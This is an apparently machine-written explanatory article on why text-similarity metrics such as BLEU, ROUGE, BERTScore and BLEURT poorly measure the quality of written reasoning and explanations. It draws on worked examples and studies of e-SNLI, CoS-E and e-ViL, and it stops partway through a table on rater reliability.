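# Why text-similarity metrics fail to measure the quality of written reasoning

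## What similarity metrics compute and what good reasoning requires

Text-similarity metrics automatically score machine-written text by how closely it resembles a reference, which is another response to the same input, usually written by a person. Overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and word sequences. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the two texts computed by a language model. Researchers built these metrics for machine translation and summarisation and later applied them to two kinds of written reasoning. These are explanations (or rationales), which are short texts that give reasons for an answer, and reasoning chains, which go from a problem to its answer in several steps. Similarity can mislead here because wrong reasoning can match a good reference almost word for word, while correct reasoning may share hardly any words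 with it.

Researchers adopted automatic scoring because human evaluation is slow and expensive. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), which introduced the summarisation metric of that name, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of a summarisation contest would take over 3,000 hours of human work. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, add that crowdsourced ratings are too slow and expensive for developers who change and retest a model daily. Explanations are probably even slower and more expensive to rate, since a rater has to follow the argument and sometimes needs training in the subject. Where a dataset already included human-written explanations, researchers could use them as references and compute BLEU scores at almost no expense.

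These metrics first gained trust because their scores agreed with human ratings, so it matters what people were rating. In the summarisation data that Lin used, judges compared each machine summary with one human summary and estimated how much of its content the machine had covered. Word overlap is closely related to that kind of content overlap. Translation is similar, because a good translation has the same meaning as the reference translation. A good argument, however, can differ in meaning from the reference argument. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide to evaluation practice, points out that most reasoning problems can be solved in many ways, and a reference usually records one of them.

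### What BLEU and ROUGE count

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation, works with n-grams, that is, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in candidate},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference})}{\sum_g \text{count of } g \text{ in candidate}}$$

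It then combines the four shares by a geometric mean and multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference. The minimum in the numerator "clips" the count, so a candidate reading "the the the the" gets credit for "the" only as often as the reference contains it. The brevity penalty is needed because precision alone would favour very short outputs. Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, the whole score is zero if no run of four words matches. This does little harm in BLEU's intended use, where it pools counts over a whole test set before dividing (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019, *BERTScore*). Anyone who wants a score for a single sentence usually smooths the counts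 first.

ROUGE-N turns the question round and takes the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate recovers. ROUGE-1, the version for single words, is therefore a recall in Lin's definition, though many later users quote the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. ROUGE-L replaces fixed runs with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. With a reference of m words, a candidate of n words and equal weight on precision and recall:

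$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Lin illustrates the advantage of ROUGE-L over ROUGE-2 with the reference "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-2 gives the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, while ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. This is an improvement, but the second candidate still gets half the maximum score even though it swaps killer and victim.

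### A worked example

In this example, the reference is a one-line solution to a school problem: "The shop had 12 apples and sold 5 so 7 apples are left." A first candidate copies it but writes 8 in place of 7. Both texts have 13 words, so the brevity penalty is 1. Because of the wrong digit, one word fails to match, along with two of the twelve word pairs, three of the eleven triples and four of the ten runs of four. The precisions are 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 6/10, and their geometric mean is about 0.76. A second candidate keeps the 7 but adds a "not". A third is a correct paraphrase that, ignoring capitals, shares only the words "the" and "sold" with the reference, and no word pairs.

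| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU (unsmoothed) | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop had 12 apples and sold 5 so 8 apples are left | No | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| The shop had 12 apples and sold 5 so 7 apples are not left | No | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Subtracting the five sold from the dozen leaves seven | Yes | 0 | 0.18 |

The example is constructed, and the paraphrase was written to avoid the reference's vocabulary. Most real explanations fall between such extremes. But the example shows that the formulas do not give more weight to the digit the conclusion depends on than to the word "shop".

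Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019) describe the same faults more generally in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, noting that BLEU and ROUGE can give high scores to scrambled sentences and texts of opposite meaning, and low scores to paraphrases. They also compared the scores with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. ROUGE correlated with the ratings at 0.47 and BLEU at 0.31, against 0.92 for a language model they had fine-tuned on the same benchmark. Fine-tuning gave the model an advantage, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a metric can capture much of the similarity in meaning that word counts miss.

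### What embeddings add

BERTScore is the best-known attempt to recover it. A language model turns every word (strictly, every word piece) of the two texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Call the vectors of the reference's m words a₁ to aₘ, and those of the candidate's n words b₁ to bₙ. The metric measures the closeness of two vectors by their cosine, which for vectors of length 1 is the inner product. It then matches greedily, each word taking its most similar counterpart in the other text:

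$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,\cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Soft matching closes part of the gap in the apple example, since "dozen" can match "12" and "seven" can match "7". It also addresses a fault that Zhang and colleagues illustrate with the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct "consumers prefer imported cars". Embeddings also carry some information about word order, which matters for arguments because "A because B" and "B because A" use the same words. On pairs of questions where a swap of words may have changed the meaning (such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York"), BERTScore separated true paraphrases from false ones with an area under the curve of 0.685, compared with 0.527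 for BLEU and 0.5 for chance.

The formula handles a single changed digit less well. Suppose that twelve of the thirteen words in the apple sentence match perfectly and that the best match for "7" has a cosine of only 0.5. The recall is then 12.5/13, or 0.96. In a chain of 200 words, the same error would lower the score by 0.0025. This arithmetic is simplified, because a changed word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours. But averaging over words tends to dilute local errors, and reasoning often fails because of such errors.

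A raw BERTScore is also hard to interpret as a grade. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022) discuss a nonsensical output that scored 0.74, and note that this need not be surprising because BERTScore typically varies within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version that subtracts the average score of randomly paired sentences. Rescaling makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't change how texts rank.

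Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT uses a BERT language model trained further to predict the rating a person would give a sentence when comparing it with its reference.

### Tests with changed numbers and negations

Several groups have measured how these scores respond to small errors that reverse or ruin a meaning, and their results seem at first to conflict. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) provides the favourable evidence. It introduced errors of 35 types, including a negation, an antonym and a wrong number, one at a time into 1,000 machine translations. A metric passes if it scores the intact translation above the damaged one. Metrics that use language models did far better than those that match strings, and most of the recent ones passed more than 95% of the time. So an embedding metric does usually give a lower score to a translation with a wrong number.

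A metric can register a serious error but lower its score only slightly. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, report the sensitivity of BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, to the DEMETR errors. A larger figure means a larger fall in the score. The sensitivity is 0.81 for an unrelated sentence, 0.15 for a negation, 0.08 for writing the sentence in lower case, 0.06 for a misspelled word and 0.05 for a replaced number, so a wrong number lowers the score less than a misspelling does. Anschütz and colleagues then trained a small BLEURT model on about 62,000 sentence pairs, most of them negations and paraphrases. Its sensitivity was 0.93 to negation but only 0.09 to replaced numbers.

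*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) gave each metric a reference sentence, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a near-copy of the reference with an error in it, then checked which candidate scored higher. For "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year", the paraphrase spells out "one hundred billion dollars" and the near-copy changes the figure to $814 billion. Other errors included negations, wrong names, wrong pronouns and omissions. BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and MoverScore (another embedding metric) performed at or below chance.

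The two results are compatible. Karpinska and colleagues hold the wording fixed, so only the error can change the score. Chen and Eger compare a wrong text worded like the reference with a correct text worded differently, and the difference in wording usually lowers the score more than the error does. Evaluating written reasoning looks much more like the second situation, because two competent solvers rarely choose the same words. However, Chen and Eger built their pairs to be hard, with the wrong text as close to the reference as possible and the right one as far away, so their failure rates don't estimate how often metrics fail on ordinary explanations. They propose scoring with natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In translation, this beat the best untrained standard metric by roughly 30 to 50% on the adversarial pairs but did worse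 than the standard metrics on ordinary benchmarks. Combining the two kinds of score improved results on both.

Other tests support the same conclusion, some more strongly than others. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the metrics that correlated best with human judgments, but were not robust to very simple edits. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. That example came from a deliberate search for such edits, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

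Newer embedding models mostly have not solved the problem for numbers. These models usually produce one vector for a whole passage, and a common way to score an explanation is to take the cosine of two such vectors. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on retrieving text by its numerical details and found an average accuracy of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy was highest, at 0.62, for decimals such as 0.5, and was at chance for four-digit integers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity of two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their value, which may explain the low accuracy. Negation is a milder problem. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), reversing the polarity of a sentence caused errors in embedding models 29.17% of the time, and many of the models were moderately robust to it.

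### What good reasoning requires

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not tell us which qualities make a text good reasoning, and the literature's terms for these qualities are inconsistent. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) sort the existing criteria into four groups in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. These are groundedness (a step agrees with the facts in the question and any documents supplied), validity (the step contains no error of inference or calculation), coherence (the earlier text has supplied what the step needs) and utility (the step helps to reach the right answer). Explanations written for people need some further distinctions, which the apple problem can illustrate.

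| Property | What it asks | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does each step follow from the premises and earlier steps? | "12 apples less the 5 sold leaves 8." |
| Factual correctness | Are the stated facts true, and true to the problem? | "The shop had 15 apples and sold 5 so 10 apples are left." |
| Coherence | Has the text introduced what each step relies on? | "Taking those away leaves 7", with no mention of the 12 or the 5 |
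| Plausibility | Does the text convince a reader? | A sound solution so clumsy that the reader doubts it |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect what led the model to its answer? | The model remembered the answer from its training data and added the subtraction afterwards |
| Usefulness | Does a reader do better at a task with the text than without it? | "The answer is 7 because 7 apples are left." |

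In practice, reasoning can have some of these properties and lack others. The sentence about 15 apples subtracts correctly from a false premise, and it scores 0.48 on BLEU and 0.85 on ROUGE-1 against the reference, well above the correct paraphrase. Invalid reasoning can also reach the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-checked solutions, where invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8% on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. Coherence is partly subjective. In an example from the survey, annotators of one dataset marked as necessary the trivial-looking step that a part of something is present in that thing, while annotators of another dataset did not.

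Faithfulness has two established meanings. Many authors use it for logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to groundedness and validity. Others use it, as in the table above, for an accurate account of the model's internal process. No comparison of texts can measure faithfulness in this second sense. One model may do the subtraction and another may recall the answer, but if both write the same sentence, any score that depends only on that sentence and its reference will be the same for both. Plausibility and usefulness raise a related problem because they depend on the reader. Researchers measure one form of usefulness as simulatability, which is how much more accurately a reader predicts an answer when shown the explanation. The survey's "utility" is narrower and concerns whether a step moves the solution towards the correct answer.

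Some of these distinctions may not be worth keeping. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge (a language model with grading instructions) rate reasoning chains on criteria taken from the survey. The ratings for faithfulness (in the sense of internal consistency), coherence and utility correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.98, while factuality correlated with these three at only 0.35 to 0.61. Chains that are good in one of the three ways may tend to be good in the others, or the single judge that produced all the ratings may have based these three on one overall assessment of each chain.

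The survey compares how well the same evaluators do on different criteria. Models that are good at detecting invalid steps also tend to be good at detecting incoherent ones. Skill at checking groundedness, however, is a poor predictor of skill at checking validity. An off-the-shelf inference model did well on groundedness but fell more than ten points behind LLM judges on validity. A metric that tracks one property of reasoning therefore needs separate evidence before anyone relies on it for another.

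### Two levels of agreement with people

Most of that evidence consists of correlations between a metric's scores and human ratings, which can mean two different things. An example-level correlation uses the score and rating of each text, while a system-level correlation uses the average score and rating of each system. Suppose three systems each write two explanations, which a metric scores from 0 to 1 and people rate from 1 to 5.

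| System | First text (metric, human) | Second text (metric, human) | Average (metric, human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 3 | 0.7, 1 | 0.4, 2 |
| B | 0.2, 4 | 0.8, 2 | 0.5, 3 |
| C | 0.3, 5 | 0.9, 3 | 0.6, 4 |

The correlation is 1 across the system averages but about −0.58 across the six texts, and within each system the metric always scores the worse explanation higher. These numbers are invented for illustration. Real data usually show a less extreme pattern, in which individual scores are noisy and averaging over thousands of texts cancels much of the noise.

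Zhang and colleagues report how well metrics correlated with human judgments in the 2018 round of an annual translation-metrics contest, both for whole systems and for single sentences. For translations from Czech into English, BLEU's correlation was 0.970 for systems and 0.233 for sentences, while BERTScore's was 0.990 and 0.404. The drop looks steeper than it is because the system figures use Pearson's coefficient and the sentence figures use Kendall's. Leaving ties aside, a Kendall coefficient of 0.233 means that BLEU ordered about 62 pairs of sentences in 100 as people did, and 0.404 means that BERTScore ordered about 70 that way, compared with 50 for random ordering. System-level correlations can also be unstable when there are few systems. For Turkish into English, with five systems, BERTScore's fell to 0.499, below BLEU's 0.657.

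Embedding metrics look best at the sentence level. On the 2017 data, Sellam and colleagues found average Pearson correlations with human ratings of 0.475 for sentence-level BLEU, 0.768 for the better version of BERTScore and 0.818 for BLEURT. These gains over BLEU are large and useful for translation.

Whether a metric must agree with human judgments of individual texts or only of system averages depends on its use. A team choosing between two models can tolerate noisy scores for individual texts if the averages rank the models correctly. Someone filtering bad explanations out of a training set, or deciding whether a patient should see a particular explanation, needs agreement on each text. Lin's original correlations for ROUGE were all system-level, calculated from the average scores of between 6 and 18 summarisation systems.

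## Explanations of sentence pairs: large BLEU gaps that people did not notice

In natural language inference, the task behind the scores that Chen and Eger proposed, a system decides whether a premise entails a second sentence (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled "neutral". If the premise describes a girl observing something in the distance and the hypothesis describes her sleeping on the ground, the right label is contradiction, and a suitable explanation is that nobody can sleep and observe at once. In 2018 Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, which adds explanations by crowdworkers to an existing collection of about 570,000 such pairs. Each training pair has one explanation, and each pair in the development and test sets has three. Researchers who trained systems on e-SNLI to explain their own labels usually scored the explanations with BLEU.

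With three human explanations per test pair, BLEU can also measure how closely people match each other. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *e-SNLI* (2018), the first reviewer noted that the models scored about 0.2 (20 on the 100-point scale that most later papers use), which was already close to the agreement between annotators. Yet when Camburu and colleagues graded 100 examples by hand, the version under review counted only 35.7% of the explanations as correct. The reviewer concluded that the BLEU scores were not very meaningful and that the field would have to rely on human grading. The reviewer was also puzzled that the explanations looked quite good, since such a low score would mean nonsense in translation. Both observations make sense if people explain the same label in different words. Good explanations then score low against each other, and a model that has learned the usual phrasing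 can match the human score with incorrect explanations.

*Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) also attributes the unreliability of automatic scoring on e-SNLI to variation in wording, and notes that researchers instead compare 50 to 100 explanations with the references by hand. In *WT5?!* (2020), Narang, Roberts and colleagues wrote that BLEU can "only loosely measure" the quality of an explanation. They still reported BLEU scores, but added a crowd study in which five people judged each of 100 explanations.

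### Seven systems and 290 crowdworkers

Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, ran what was then the largest crowd study of such explanations. To test whether outside knowledge improves a system's explanations, they built several systems that draw on different sources of it and added WT5-11B, the strongest published system at the time. The seven systems they showed to people fall into two groups by BLEU score, with none scoring between 20.1 and 26.9.

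| System | How it works | Label accuracy (%) | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | Vanilla plus generated background facts | 88.97 | 18.84 | −0.822 |
| COMET+Cont | COMET and Cont combined | 89.07 | 19.66 | −0.809 |
| Vanilla | Inference network with BERT embeddings | 89.20 | 19.71 | −0.820 |
| Cont | Vanilla with attention adjusted by a knowledge graph | 89.02 | 20.1 | −0.799 |
| GPT-LF | GPT-2, fine-tuned to write a label and then an explanation | 89.70 | 26.90 | −0.577 |
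| Filtered ensemble | Several systems vote on the label and GPT-LF explains it | 90.24 | 27.09 | −0.577 |
| WT5-11B | T5 model with about 11 billion parameters | 92.3 | 29.01 | −0.511 |

In the premise of one pair from the study, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by. In the hypothesis, he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. The reference explanation is that he does either one or the other. COMET's explanation was "the man is either playing the accordion or a mime", WT5-11B's was that he cannot do both at the same time, and GPT-LF's was "Happy people are not angry people." The ROUGE-1 (F1) scores against the reference are 0.55 for COMET, 0.41 for WT5-11B and 0.28 for GPT-LF. COMET has the lowest average BLEU of the seven systems, but here it shares the reference's "either … or".

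For the ratings, two annotators sorted 250 test pairs by how much outside knowledge they require. Schuff and colleagues then drew 100 of the 179 pairs on which the annotators agreed, 50 that need little outside knowledge and 50 that need a lot. Crowdworkers saw each pair with a label and an explanation, which came from one of the seven systems or from the dataset itself. They judged whether the label was correct, whether the explanation supported it, whether the explanation was grammatical and whether it included the common sense required. Five people rated each item, giving 500 ratings per system on each question. The researchers collected responses from 290 crowdworkers and discarded the 31% that took less than five minutes.

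Some workers say yes more readily than others, and some sentence pairs are harder. Schuff and colleagues therefore fitted mixed models, which are regressions that estimate the effect of the system while giving each worker and each sentence pair its own baseline. They then compared all pairs of systems, correcting for the number of comparisons.

COMET and WT5-11B differ by 10.17 BLEU points and 0.31 BLEURT, the largest gaps in the study on both metrics, but people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any of the four questions. Only two pairs of systems differed significantly on any question, both on whether the explanation supported the label. The filtered ensemble differed from Vanilla (p < 0.0055) and from COMET+Cont (p < 0.0029). The ensemble isn't the best system on any of the automatic scores, and neither Vanilla nor COMET+Cont is the worst on any of them. BLEURT did no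 better than BLEU, although Schuff and colleagues had included it because earlier work found that it tracks ratings of explanations more closely.

The systems with high BLEU scores were not consistently better at reasoning either. Schuff and colleagues also tested label accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult inference problems. GPT-LF had the best average, but it scored only 28.80% on numerical problems, compared with 40.28% for Cont, whose BLEU score is almost seven points lower. GPT-LF was also about ten points behind Cont on the problems with distracting negations. These figures don't directly measure the quality of the explanations, but they are evidence against treating a higher BLEU score as a sign of better reasoning in general.

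### How much a missing difference proves

Schuff and colleagues describe an "alarming disconnect" between automatic scores and human ratings, but their data support a weaker claim. Finding no significant difference between two systems does not show that they are equal, because the test may lack the precision to tell them apart. Suppose that raters say yes to 80% of explanations and that all 500 ratings per system are independent. Eight conditions give 28 pairs to compare, and after the usual correction for multiple comparisons, two systems would have to differ by roughly 8 percentage points to count as significantly different. The mixed models change this threshold somewhat, but a real five-point advantage for WT5-11B could easily have gone undetected. To show that the systems are equally good, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, and then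 show that the true difference is smaller.

Both significant differences also matched the BLEU ranking. The filtered ensemble scores about 7.4 points above Vanilla and COMET+Cont, and the paper's discussion implies that people preferred it too. Even this result looks fragile, however, because GPT-LF did not differ significantly from Vanilla, though its BLEU score is within 0.19 of the ensemble's. GPT-LF writes the ensemble's explanations, so the two should produce the same text whenever they agree on the label. Chance probably played a large part in which comparisons reached significance.

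The label ratings give some indication of how carefully people judged. In the reference condition, raters saw the dataset's own labels, which are correct by definition, whereas COMET gets about 11 labels in 100 wrong on the full test set. Yet the label ratings did not differ significantly between systems (p = 0.07), and the dataset's labels had the lowest estimated chance of being rated "correct". Either a good number of the dataset's labels are debatable or many raters were not reading closely. If raters missed wrong labels, they presumably also missed subtler faults in explanations. One rater marked the explanation "playing a piano requires one to be on the hands" as correct but its grammar as wrong. The yes/no format also hides differences in quality, because a barely adequate explanation and an excellent one both get a yes.

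BLEU scores also depend on the software used to compute them. Narang and colleagues reported 33.7 for WT5-11B, but Schuff and colleagues got 29.01 from the same explanations with a different implementation. The 4.7-point difference is almost half of the largest gap in the study.

So readers may not notice a difference of ten BLEU points on e-SNLI. The study does not show that BLEU is unrelated to quality, and because it compares whole systems, it does not report how well BLEU correlates with human ratings of single explanations. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of images, does report such correlations for automatic metrics, and the highest was only 0.293.

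### When the reference is poor

The human-written explanations ranked in the lower half of the eight conditions on all four questions, though not significantly below any system. Schuff and colleagues point out that in the earlier crowd study by Narang and colleagues, WT5-11B's explanations had a correctness rating 12% higher than the references. If that is right, a better formula can't fix similarity scores on e-SNLI, because a system that writes better explanations than the crowdworkers did has to depart from their text and loses points for doing so.

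Narang and colleagues found far worse references in CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for multiple-choice questions about common sense. One question asks what you fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer", but the reference explanation is "health complications". Another reference is "american horror comedy film directed". A system would have to write nonsense to get a perfect BLEU score on such an item. They still reported BLEU on CoS-E, but warned readers to treat the scores with caution.

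It is less clear whether e-SNLI's references are poor in the same way. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers a reference and an explanation by the language model GPT-3 side by side, for 250 items from each dataset. On e-SNLI, people preferred the reference in 63.6% of comparisons and GPT-3's explanation in 24.8%. When the researchers gave GPT-3 better examples to imitate, those rates changed to 49.6% and 40.7%. With the better examples, people preferred CoS-E's references in 7.2% of comparisons and GPT-3's explanations in 78.9%. Other researchers later built ECQA to repair CoS-E, with new explanations for the same kind of question, and people preferred its references almost as often as GPT-3's explanations.

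These results don't necessarily contradict the two earlier studies. GPT-3 saw only a handful of examples, while WT5-11B had trained on all of e-SNLI, so the references could be better than GPT-3's explanations and worse than WT5-11B's. People may also notice differences in a direct comparison that they miss when judging one text at a time. The human judgments have weaknesses too. Agreement between raters in the two e-SNLI contests was low (0.3 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When Wiegreffe and colleagues separately examined what makes an explanation acceptable, acceptability correlated more with grammar (0.31) than with support for the label (0.22) or new information (0.05). Raters may therefore reward plausibility and fluency more than sound reasons.

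Poor references are a much better explanation for the failure of similarity scores on CoS-E than on e-SNLI. But even good references can be incomplete. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, cites evidence that human explanations in several datasets leave out part of what a reader needs to justify the label. With the better prompts, people liked GPT-3's explanation at least as much as the e-SNLI reference in about half of the comparisons, and in those cases differing from the reference doesn't show that an explanation is worse.

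### The metrics in 2026

Researchers still report these scores on e-SNLI. A chapter of Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports SacreBLEU (a standardised implementation of BLEU) and BERTScore for explanations of e-SNLI pairs. The chapter reprints work that Yuan, Sun and colleagues first posted in 2024 as *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*. They justify the scores as a measure of plausibility, since earlier work treats similarity to human-written explanations as a sign of how plausible a text will seem to users. They also use BLEU to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

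Their method finds the parts of the input that most influenced the model's label and uses them to guide the explanation. Its variants highlight single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. Three doctoral students rated 100 explanations from each version from 1 to 7, so the ratings can be compared with the similarity scores.

| Version (T5 model, e-SNLI) | SacreBLEU | BERTScore | Overall quality (1–7) |
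|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.430 | 0.894 | 6.28 |
| Guided by single words | 16.106 | 0.899 | 6.06 |
| Guided by pairs of words | 16.106 | 0.899 | 6.37 |
| Guided by pairs of phrases | 16.119 | 0.899 | 6.26 |

All three guided versions beat ordinary fine-tuning on both similarity scores, but only one was rated higher. Guidance by single words and guidance by pairs of words tie exactly on similarity, yet they received the lowest and the highest ratings. The students agreed only weakly on overall quality (0.29 on average between pairs of raters), so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 could be noise. That is no reason to trust the similarity scores instead, because the guided versions gained only about 0.7 BLEU points, less than a tenth of the gap that Schuff and colleagues' raters failed to notice.

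The main claim Sun and her co-authors make is about faithfulness and does not rest on similarity. They test faithfulness by inserting a word into the input and, if the label changes, checking whether the new explanation mentions that word. They use similarity as supporting evidence that the explanations are plausible, but human ratings of the same texts are more direct evidence of that.

*Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations across languages, uses BERTScore to back up span agreement, a measure based on exact word overlap. On e-SNLI, the two scores rise and fall together. For one model working in Chinese, span agreement drops from 0.597 to 0.516 when the explanation is in English, and BERTScore drops from 0.738 to 0.689. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on exact wording. But both scores measure resemblance to a human annotation, so they cannot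 show that readers would find the explanations more convincing.

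## Explanations of images: weak correlation with human ratings

Unlike the study by Schuff and colleagues, *e-ViL* tests metrics on single texts, which are explanations of images. Its models answer a question about a picture and justify the answer in a sentence or so. The 2021 paper contained the largest study up to that time of how automatic metrics correlate with human ratings of explanations.

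The study covered four models and three datasets. VQA-X contains simple questions about photographs, such as which sport people are playing. e-SNLI-VE consists of sentence pairs from e-SNLI with each premise replaced by the photograph it describes. The model has to decide whether the image entails or contradicts the other sentence. VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning) contains questions about images from films, often about motives or consequences. One question is what would happen if one character gave another a bottle of wine. The reference explanation is that the recipient would get drunk, because he is sad and sad people tend to drink too much.

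For each model on each dataset, the researchers drew 300 questions that the model had answered correctly, which gave 3,600 explanations. Three crowdworkers judged each one. They first answered the question, and the researchers ignored the judgments of anyone who got it wrong. That left 3,566 explanations with at least one usable judgment. The workers saw the model's explanation and the human-written reference without knowing which was which, and rated whether each justified the answer, given the image and the question. A "yes" counted as 1, a "weak yes" as 2/3, a "weak no" as 1/3 and a "no" as 0, and the average was the explanation's human score.

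The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders, between the human scores and each of five metrics. METEOR is an overlap metric that also matches word stems and synonyms.

| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
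| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

On VCR, the correlations for BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L did not differ significantly from zero. If scores and ratings were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.293 would mean that BERTScore ranks two randomly chosen explanations in the same order as people do about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure would be about 65% for BERTScore on VQA-X and about 51% for BLEU-4 on VCR.

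Even the correlations pooled across all datasets somewhat overstate how well the metrics match human ratings. Explanations on VQA-X get higher human and metric scores than those on VCR, so part of the pooled correlation reflects the difference between datasets. For every metric in the table, the pooled correlation is higher than the average of the correlations for the three individual datasets.

The researchers still used a combination of automatic scores to choose their models' settings, because having people rate one model on one dataset cost over $100. On VCR, the combined score ranked one model first out of four, while people ranked it third. However, *CUS-QA* (2025) found that in question answering, metrics are generally better at ranking systems than at judging single answers.

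### Two good reasons and one reference

The paper uses the question "Is the girl happy?" to illustrate the main difficulty. One correct explanation for "yes" is "Because she has a big smile on her face", and another is "Because her team just scored a goal". The first gives a sign of her happiness and the second a cause, so even a metric that measured meaning perfectly would score one poorly against the other.

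A simple model shows how quickly this lowers a correlation. Suppose a question has k valid explanations, all equally common, and the reference records one of them. An ideal similarity metric gives 1 to any text with the reference's reason, however worded, and 0 to every other text. If a share p of the explanations is valid, the correlation between the metric and validity is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{k-p}}$$

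If half of the explanations are valid, r is 1 when there is one valid reason, 0.58 when there are two, 0.33 when there are five and 0.23 when there are ten. The metric makes no mistakes about meaning, but r falls because a growing share of the valid explanations scores zero, the same as the invalid ones. Real metrics give partial credit and real ratings have more than two levels, so these values only illustrate the trend.

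An example from e-SNLI-VE shows that similarity scores also depend on wording. The hypothesis is that people are flying kites at the beach, but the photograph shows a street. The reference explanation is "construction site is different from the beach". The best of the four models wrote "People cannot be flying kites while they are standing on a street", a good explanation that shares no words with the reference. Another model wrote that people cannot be "flying and flying at the same time", which is nonsense but gets a higher ROUGE-1 score because it shares the word "the" with the reference.

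The researchers suggest that VCR has the lowest correlations because its explanations are more complex or speculative, which leaves more ways to explain the same answer. Many VQA-X explanations, by contrast, are easy to guess from the answer alone, such as that a woman is surfing "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard". Poor references are a less likely cause. Crowdworkers answered "yes" or "weak yes" for 91.4% of the references on VQA-X, 87.9% on VCR and 82.8% on e-SNLI-VE, so if reference quality explained the pattern, e-SNLI-VE should have the lowest correlations. However, nobody counted the valid explanations per question, so the researchers' suggestion remains untested. On VCR, the models also averaged only about 4 points out of 100 on BLEU-4, which leaves little variation to correlate with human ratings.

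*VCRScore* (2025) reports correlations with human ratings of image captions on two test sets: 0.472 and 0.431 for BERTScore, 0.376 and 0.468 for METEOR, and 0.174 and 0.218 for BLEU. The BERTScore correlations are close to the one for VQA-X, where some explanations do little more than describe the image.

### How much rater noise can explain

Human ratings are noisy, and noise lowers any correlation with them. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the texts. If the raters' errors are independent of the metric, then

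$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \cdot \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

so even a perfect metric could not exceed the square root of the reliability. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives this cap by imagining a predictor that always gives the average rating a text would receive from the whole population of raters. Averaging several ratings raises the cap. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of n ratings has reliability nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

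The *e-ViL* paper does not report agreement between raters, so the size of its cap has to be assumed. The table shows what the assumed values imply for three raters and BERTScore's overall correlation of 0.293. The last column gives the expected correlation between one additional rater and the average of the three. All values are approximate because the formulas apply to Pearson rather than Spearman correlations.

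| Assumed reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average | Cap | BERTScore, corrected for noise | One additional rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
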